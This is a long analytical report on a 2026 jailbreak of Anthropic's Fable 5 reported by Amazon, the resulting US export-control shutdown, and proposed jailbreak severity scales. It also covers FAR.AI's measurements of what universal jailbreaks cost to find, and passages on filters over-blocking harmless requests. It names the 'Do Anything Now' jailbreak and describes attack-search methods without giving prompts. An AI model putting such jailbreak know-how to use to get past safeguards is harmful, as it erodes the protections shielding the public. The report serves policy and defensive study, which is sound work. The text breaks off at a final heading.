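Both definitions can mislead. Under Anthropic's strict definition, a company can say that nobody has jailbroken its model while people regularly get answers that its filters should have stopped. The loose definition makes cautious developers look worse, because the more harmless requests they block, the more harmless answers critics can present as breaches. Fable 5 had the widest safety margin Anthropic had ever set, and in Moussouris's account it was the only model that refused to review the code. If Opus 4.8 had produced the same list of flaws on request, nobody would have called it a jailbreak, because it had no filter blocking the request.

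It is clearer to say separately whether a technique got past a filter and how much the resulting answer helps an attacker. The technique in Amazon's report got past the filter, but the resulting answers apparently gave an attacker no help on the targets tried. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a severity scale that scores the two separately.

### What others need in order to weigh a report

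Most of the June argument was about details that Amazon's researchers probably knew but the public did not. The table lists those that would have mattered most.

| Detail to record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer, and with which safeguards | Whether an answer came from Fable 5 or from Opus 4.8 |
| All attempts, including failures | Whether the technique works every time or once in fifty |
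| Where the flaws came from and how much code the model saw | Whether the model could have remembered the flaw, or had little to search |
| What people did after the model answered | Whether Fable 5 or a specialist built the exploit demonstration |
| The same tasks on other models, with equal effort | Whether the answer improves on the baseline |
| Some targets that weaker models fail on | Whether the technique releases the skills that set Mythos apart |

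A researcher can publish the targets, scores and comparisons, and give the bypass prompts only to the developer and an independent tester such as CAISI or UK AISI. If the targets include unpatched flaws, the researcher also has to withhold those details until the flaws are patched.

Anthropic now invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting platform HackerOne, and reviews the submissions itself. This gets a weakness to the people who can fix it, but it also means that Anthropic, which has the most to lose, first judges how serious the weakness is. A researcher who fears that the company will play down a finding could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day they submit it, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and release the text once the weakness is fixed.

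## The export-control order on Fable 5: from a report to a shutdown

The US government restricted Fable 5 about a day after Amazon reported the jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
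| 12 June | Officials press Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model; the Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are offline by about 10 p.m. |
| 13–16 June | Anthropic's staff hold talks with officials and reach no agreement |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

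### The calls of 11 and 12 June

Jassy may not have set out to report the jailbreak that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials suggested he tell Bessent directly. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. Other accounts conflict with parts of this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to thezvi, the Financial Times reported that Jassy had discussed only general worries about AI.

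At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. If any of them had found a separate weakness, the government's evidence was stronger than the public record suggests, but calls that only passed on Amazon's finding would have added no new evidence.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites government sources who said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.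 Bessent told Amodei this was a "bad decision". Sacks said afterwards that Amodei had refused. Both descriptions may be fair, since an official who wants a model offline within hours will hear a request for more time as a refusal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told Amodei by phone that a letter was coming. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei read the letter, realised that it would force the models offline, and called back, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

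On paper, the order was narrower than a shutdown. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

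### The government's case

Officials argued that Amazon had shown the barrier around Fable 5 could fail. They said the barrier kept users from reaching Mythos, which Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release, and that the government had to step in because the company would neither repair the barrier nor withdraw the model. In a post on X, Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, and that the order had nothing to do with the company's earlier disputes with the government.

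The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, looked at Amazon's findings before the order, and a White House official told Politico that the administration felt it had "proof". The NSA could certainly have confirmed that the technique worked, but Anthropic did not deny that. The two sides disagreed about whether the technique could give users access to the skills that set Mythos apart, and the government has not published a test of this.

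Officials do say they ran their own tests. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. Asked who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any test of Amazon's technique before the order must have been quick. Kessler may have meant earlier work, since Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. If so, those tests apparently didn't alarm anyone enough to stop the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the planned date several times and that nobody objected.

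Another set of tests concerned Mythos itself. On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carried a more modest account that a US official later gave the Associated Press. According to the official, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it had identified certain flaws within hours, but this did not mean that it had exploited them in that time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* reports that the journalist who had covered Warner's remark in The Economist also clarified that this was an authorised exercise under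 simulated conditions, with Mythos working alongside other tools.

Even the modest version helps explain the government's alarm, because it suggests that a complete failure of Fable 5's filters would be serious. But the tests used Mythos, so they are not evidence that Amazon's technique had caused or could cause such a failure.

The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion may go back to an earlier dispute. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm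 that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a telecommunications firm soon after officials asked it to. Axios reports that, according to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the order. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

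This history helps explain why the order came so quickly. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic's judgement about who should have Mythos were unlikely to accept its judgement that a jailbreak was minor. The history also makes the order poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was, because the same report might have led to a much milder response if another company had built the model.

### Anthropic's reply

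Anthropic answered that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had said so when it released Fable 5, and had designed the safeguards to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, with monitoring to detect any that succeeded. The company wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

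How well Anthropic's objection answers the government depends on what officials demanded. Herrera and Nolan relay press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. No company can supply those, so the objection is decisive against that demand. Sacks described a smaller demand, which Anthropic could meet and eventually did, to fix this particular flaw or withdraw the model until it was fixed.

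The smaller demand would still be severe if the government applied it to every finding. Hall's tests at 0DIN had found at least 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5. If officials had ordered the model offline for each one in turn, and each repair had taken 18 days, Fable 5 would have been unavailable for more than six months. A government that wants to recall models over jailbreaks therefore needs a way to tell the serious ones from the rest.

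Officials had a partial answer to the claim that their standard would halt the whole industry. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the threat depends on the ability of the model behind the filter, which explains why the government left GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 alone although both could find the flaws in Amazon's test. But it also means that any bypass of a Mythos-class model's filters would count as a threat, almost regardless of what the user got from it.

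Anthropic's conduct is open to criticism even if its technical argument was right. Thezvi considers the government's reasoning nonsense but still thinks the company should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. A future request may be made for a good reason, and it would help if companies were already used to complying. A voluntary pause of a few days would have done Anthropic little harm compared with what followed. But a company that withdraws a product within 90 minutes, without hearing the evidence, gives officials no reason to produce any. Amodei had written earlier that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against arbitrary decisions. On 12 June, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power and said that this order did not meet those conditions.

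### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

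The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power requires proof that anyone has misused the item. Commerce also relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country.

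Lawyers doubted that these rules apply to someone typing a question into Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control. The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Particular answers might also qualify, if they contain information needed to develop or use equipment that the rules already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. That argument would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The broadest reading, that any use of the running model is an export, has the least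 support.

BIS had long taken the opposite view of remote software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry relies on, it did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export as long as the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

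Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend the order. A foreign laboratory could use distillation to train its own model on Fable 5's answers. Access would then leak some of the technology, even though the user never sees the weights. The essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer converts into object code that is very hard to read. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

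The order's scope was also a problem. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, so a Canadian hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese ministry did. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Rozenshtein was less critical than most, writing three days after the order that the legal framework was at least plausible and the facts were unclear.

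No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court during those weeks. Thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the main legal question, but that suing might rule out a negotiated solution.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had meanwhile asked Commerce which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether it had tested all of them against the same standard. These are the right questions about uplift, but Commerce was not legally required to answer them before acting. Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed"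 letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive.

### Encryption and intrusion software

The United States has tried before to control exports of software that serves both attack and defence. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies that wanted to sell abroad usually had to weaken their products to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. By 1995 people with a network of ordinary workstations could try them all in days. The controls did little to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and its supporters later printed the source code in books, which the rules did not restrict, so that people overseas could scan it back into a computer. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000,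 but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

The later case is closer to the Fable 5 dispute. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When Commerce proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers objected that the definitions also covered much of their own work. A company might have needed a licence to send a foreign colleague details of a flaw, or a tool for testing its own network. Commerce dropped the proposal and went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Commerce issued the American rule in 2021, with broad exceptions for defensive work.

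A TechCrunch article summarised in AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* concludes that export controls on cyber tools do not work, because people copy the software and vendors move to countries with looser rules. This is only partly true of Fable 5. Anyone with a copy of the encryption program PGP could pass it on, but Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the company switched it off worldwide in an evening. The comparison with PGP fits an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 much better, because people can copy it just as freely.

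The Wassenaar case is more useful for showing how to write such a rule. The members took four years to separate attack tools from defensive work, which they did by exempting particular activities. Lutnick's order had no such exemptions. It even covered Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use and which had no cybersecurity filter for Amazon's technique to bypass. Thezvi points out that it also shut out UK AISI, one of the institutes that had been testing Fable 5's safeguards. For two weeks, the order kept the models from some of the people best able to assess how serious the problem was.

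### The terms of return

Anthropic's negotiators included its co-founder Tom Brown. One of Axios' sources said his technical knowledge allowed detailed discussions with government specialists about how the models behave under stress. According to a US official, the company arrived wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA tested its changes and said they were not good enough, so Anthropic made more changes.

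Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it is the less restricted product. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month. Lutnick's letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again. Officials may have restored Mythos 5 first because they could vet each institution using it, whereas Fable 5's safety with the public depended on the classifiers that Amazon had got past.

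Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from that letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

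Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, objects that the letter set no criteria for restoring it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

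### How much danger the fix removed

The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, so the classifier probably denies an attacker almost nothing on Amazon's examples. If those answers had been the danger, the government would have had to act against at least eight other models as well.

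The fix makes more sense as protection against what the technique might have done on harder targets. CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes, which is some evidence for this worry because it suggests that their testers could still get something they disliked. The testers may equally have found that slight variations of the original request still worked, which would show that the fix was incomplete without showing that the answers were dangerous. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened.

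Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement includes the filters that the government had treated on 12 June as having failed. Both positions can be true, since a strong system can have one weak point, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the weak point exposed Mythos. A fuller statement from CAISI itself would carry more weight than Anthropic's report of its verdict.

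The lifting of the order also reveals little about the original risk. Officials would have lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak if it had been dangerous, but even if it had been harmless, they would have needed a fix and some promises to withdraw the order without admitting a mistake. Most of Anthropic's promises concerned future models and would not have closed a gap in Fable 5, but they are consistent with the government wanting more say over releases in general.

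Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier interrupted, but an invented example shows how to weigh those interruptions against the risk. Suppose the classifier interrupted an extra 10,000 harmless requests a day and each interruption cost $2 in lost time, for a total of $20,000 a day. If there was a 1% chance that Amazon's technique enabled Mythos-level attacks, the classifier would be worth having if those attacks would have caused more than $2 million of damage a day. Serious hacking could fairly easily cause that much damage, so even a weak suspicion could justify the fix.

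The shutdown needed much stronger evidence. If losing both models cost their users $20 million a day, the same 1% suspicion would justify the shutdown only if the attacks would have caused more than $2 billion of damage a day. This calculation leaves out the flaws that Project Glasswing's members did not find while Mythos 5 was offline. Anthropic could probably have taken a narrower measure by sending all code repair to Opus 4.8 while it trained the classifier. That would have annoyed programmers but kept Fable 5 running for everyone else and left Mythos 5 with the defenders.

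## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026 Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor and US officials treated it as a threat to national security, but they had no common scale for comparing those judgements. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In July Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it hopes will let developers and governments discuss jailbreak risk in consistent terms.

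The scale covers only cybersecurity. For biology, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

### How the scale works

A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Output that existing tools already provide |
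| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work | The user needs great skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

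A technique that takes weeks of skilled prompting but produces an exploit few specialists could write would score high on capability gain, which concerns hacking expertise, and low on ease of weaponization, which concerns prompting expertise. False alarms reduce the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only one is real, the attacker still needs a specialist to identify it.

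The reviewer adds up the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. Adding points on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the underlying quantities. If one point stood for three times the risk, two more points would mean nine times, whichever axes they came from.

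Because the score is a sum rather than a product, a technique that gives attackers nothing new, and so adds no risk, could still earn points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0. For example, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes how users of the first ChatGPT could add a text called "Do Anything Now" to almost any request and get an answer the model would otherwise have refused. That technique was universal, easy and public, but it would still rate CJS-0 for any hacking task on which the model could provide no more than a search engine could find.

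Reviewers may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer can't fix the weakness soon; or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones to make the overall risk materially worse. The rule stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing result after the calculation. It offers less protection than it seems to, because the four scores also depend on judgement, and a developer that wanted a low rating could choose a low score for capability gain. Anthropic does not explain whether a reviewer may raise a finding's level once a zero has ended the scoring.

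### Two worked examples

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in logging software used by a vast number of Java programs. The flaw came to light in December 2021 and let attackers take control of servers remotely. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been rated as serious. If someone did the same with a present-day model, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

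A CJS rating is therefore incomplete without a date and a list of the tools the reviewer used for comparison. It also has the same weakness as the marginal-risk argument, because the same answer scores lower as public models improve.

The technique that Amazon reported makes a harder example. The scoring below is an illustration based on the public facts, not an official rating.

Anthropic found that other models could identify the same flaws and reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The jailbreak provided no capability gain on those targets, so the scoring stops at CJS-0.

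Now suppose a reviewer believed that the technique would also let Fable 5 find flaws that other public models miss. The gain would then be above zero and the other axes would count:

- **Breadth** would be above zero, since the technique worked on several flaws, although all the work involved reviewing and repairing code.
- **Ease of weaponization** would depend on whose account the reviewer accepted. Moussouris describes several manual steps, while Anthropic says the model itself produced the exploit code.
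- **Discoverability** could be anything from zero to full marks. Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple, which suggests a high score, but a trusted reporter had kept it confidential, which under the draft earns a zero. Anthropic does not say which consideration wins.

A single judgement about capability gain could therefore move the rating from CJS-0 to a much higher level, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that judgement in June. The scale could not have settled the dispute, but it would have made clear that the missing test was a trial of the technique on flaws that weaker models fail to find. It would also have given no weight to the officials' main worry, that someone had breached the barrier at all. In thezvi's comparison with the escaped bear, the scale rates the damage to the flowers and not the state of the cage, though a reviewer can raise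 the level.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

On 10 November, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was proposing a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes, so the clearest change is that a broader group is now proposing the scale.

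The Frontier Model Forum's board included representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already worked on the July draft, so support from OpenAI and Meta would add the most. A board seat does not show that a company has agreed to rate its own jailbreaks this way.

### Who sets the baseline and who does the scoring

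Because a zero for capability gain overrides everything else, whoever chooses the baseline largely controls the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question a year before the Fable 5 dispute. For the baseline, the July draft lists scanners, fuzzers (programs that bombard software with unusual input), public exploit frameworks and comparable public resources. The 30 June announcement, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, also explicitly included weaker AI models.

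Even when the tools are named, the reviewer still has to decide how hard to try with them, and that effort made a great difference in AISLE's and Semgrep's tests on the FreeBSD flaw. A developer could lower the rating by giving the comparison models every advantage, and a critic could raise it by giving them none.

It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other companies' models with their safeguards bypassed. An attacker who can easily jailbreak a rival model already has its help, so leaving that model out would overstate the gain. But including it has the perverse effect that one company's poor safeguards lower the severity scores of every other company's failures.

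The scorer's interests matter for the same reason. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Gleave, who leads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. The two want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

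Developers have information that outsiders lack. Anthropic, for example, can check which model produced an answer, run the same request without safeguards and search its records for other people using the technique. Developers should probably supply this evidence and let someone else assign the final score. Resilient Cyber suggests an existing standards group such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The founding members of that project include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so the companies concerned would still be involved.

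### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

CVSS is a natural model because software companies, like AI developers, face security flaws that they can reduce but never eliminate. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If jailbreaks will always exist, developers need a way to decide which ones to fix first.

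The comparison is weaker in other respects. A CVSS base score describes a flaw in a particular product and doesn't fall because a rival's product has a similar flaw, but a CJS rating can fall without any change to the model or the technique. Software makers can usually remove a flaw with a patch, whereas the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report doesn't block the technique every time, so someone would have to rate the variations that still work.

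Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* notes that a nonprofit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, owns CVSS. The CJS draft came from companies whose models it would rate.

Experience with CVSS also suggests how people might misuse a jailbreak score. For years the US government set repair deadlines largely by base scores, which describe how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that gives more weight to actual exploitation. Security teams can also use EPSS, a separate score that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

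A system like EPSS would be hard to build for jailbreaks. EPSS relies on data from many companies that monitor internet traffic, such as GreyNoise, whereas attempts to jailbreak a closed model appear mainly in its developer's own records.

A single score also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. The same technique may work on both, but only the agent can do serious damage by itself. A government that ordered a shutdown once a jailbreak reached, say, CJS-3 would repeat the mistake of treating a severity score as a complete measure of risk.

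0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another scheme inspired by CVSS, scores a technique across models, topics and scenarios. That would capture whether a jailbreak works on several companies' models, which the CJS axes largely leave out. This matters because each company would have to fix the problem separately.

### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

Vassilev's proof implies that jailbreaks exist, but not that they are easy to find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difficulty in dollars. Their team at FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. A price based on many attempts depends much less on luck than a report of one success.

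They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each field.

To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per field. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. This is narrower than CNAS's meaning, which allows for requests in unrelated fields.

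The choice of requests avoids much of the argument over Amazon's report. Specialists helped remove questions with an obvious legitimate use, so a successful answer was usually one the safeguards should clearly have stopped. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and industrial knowledge overlap more.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations did far better, with 385 of 500 working on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

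The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each field by random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
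| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These estimates assume an attacker who screens out weak combinations cheaply, then tests the promising ones about 100 times to check that they are reliable. They also treat near-identical jailbreaks as partial duplicates. Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives a simpler average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro across all fields.

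FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the averages and adds a figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, far below the $206 in the table. It also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field, but according to the technical report, no combination was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What the prices mean

Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. They calculate this from an upper limit on the share of random combinations that would work. If none of 1,000 combinations works, for example, that share could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The real cost could be far higher than $14,200. The bound mostly reflects how much testing they did, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than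 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The absolute prices depend on the method. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening would pay an estimated $954 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and $6,200 for one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under every setting tested. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

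The biology results call for particular caution because some jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. AI graders decided which answers counted as successes, and in a check against human graders they missed 33% of the successful biology answers. If they missed that share for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses were probably uneven, though. The graders also missed 27% of the successful explosives answers, which would have capped scores at 73% if spread evenly across jailbreaks, yet the study found universal jailbreaks there.

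The tests also excluded methods that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to be the most effective against well-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the tests, to help with cyberattacks. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, but that every system tested eventually failed.

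FAR.AI therefore presents its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a floor. To meet it, a model must resist readily available attacks of the kinds tested, using defences that other developers have already described publicly and deployed. These include separate filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. A model can pass and still be insecure, but failing shows that its developer has left out protections that competitors use.

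A price also measures only how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or gave an attacker any uplift. A $58 jailbreak of a model with little knowledge could matter less than a $50,000 jailbreak of one that can write new exploits, so the price is most useful alongside a score for capability gain.

The price also does not penalise excessive caution. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and for answering harmless ones.

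Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. It estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, which are for a reusable technique.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak predicts a broad one

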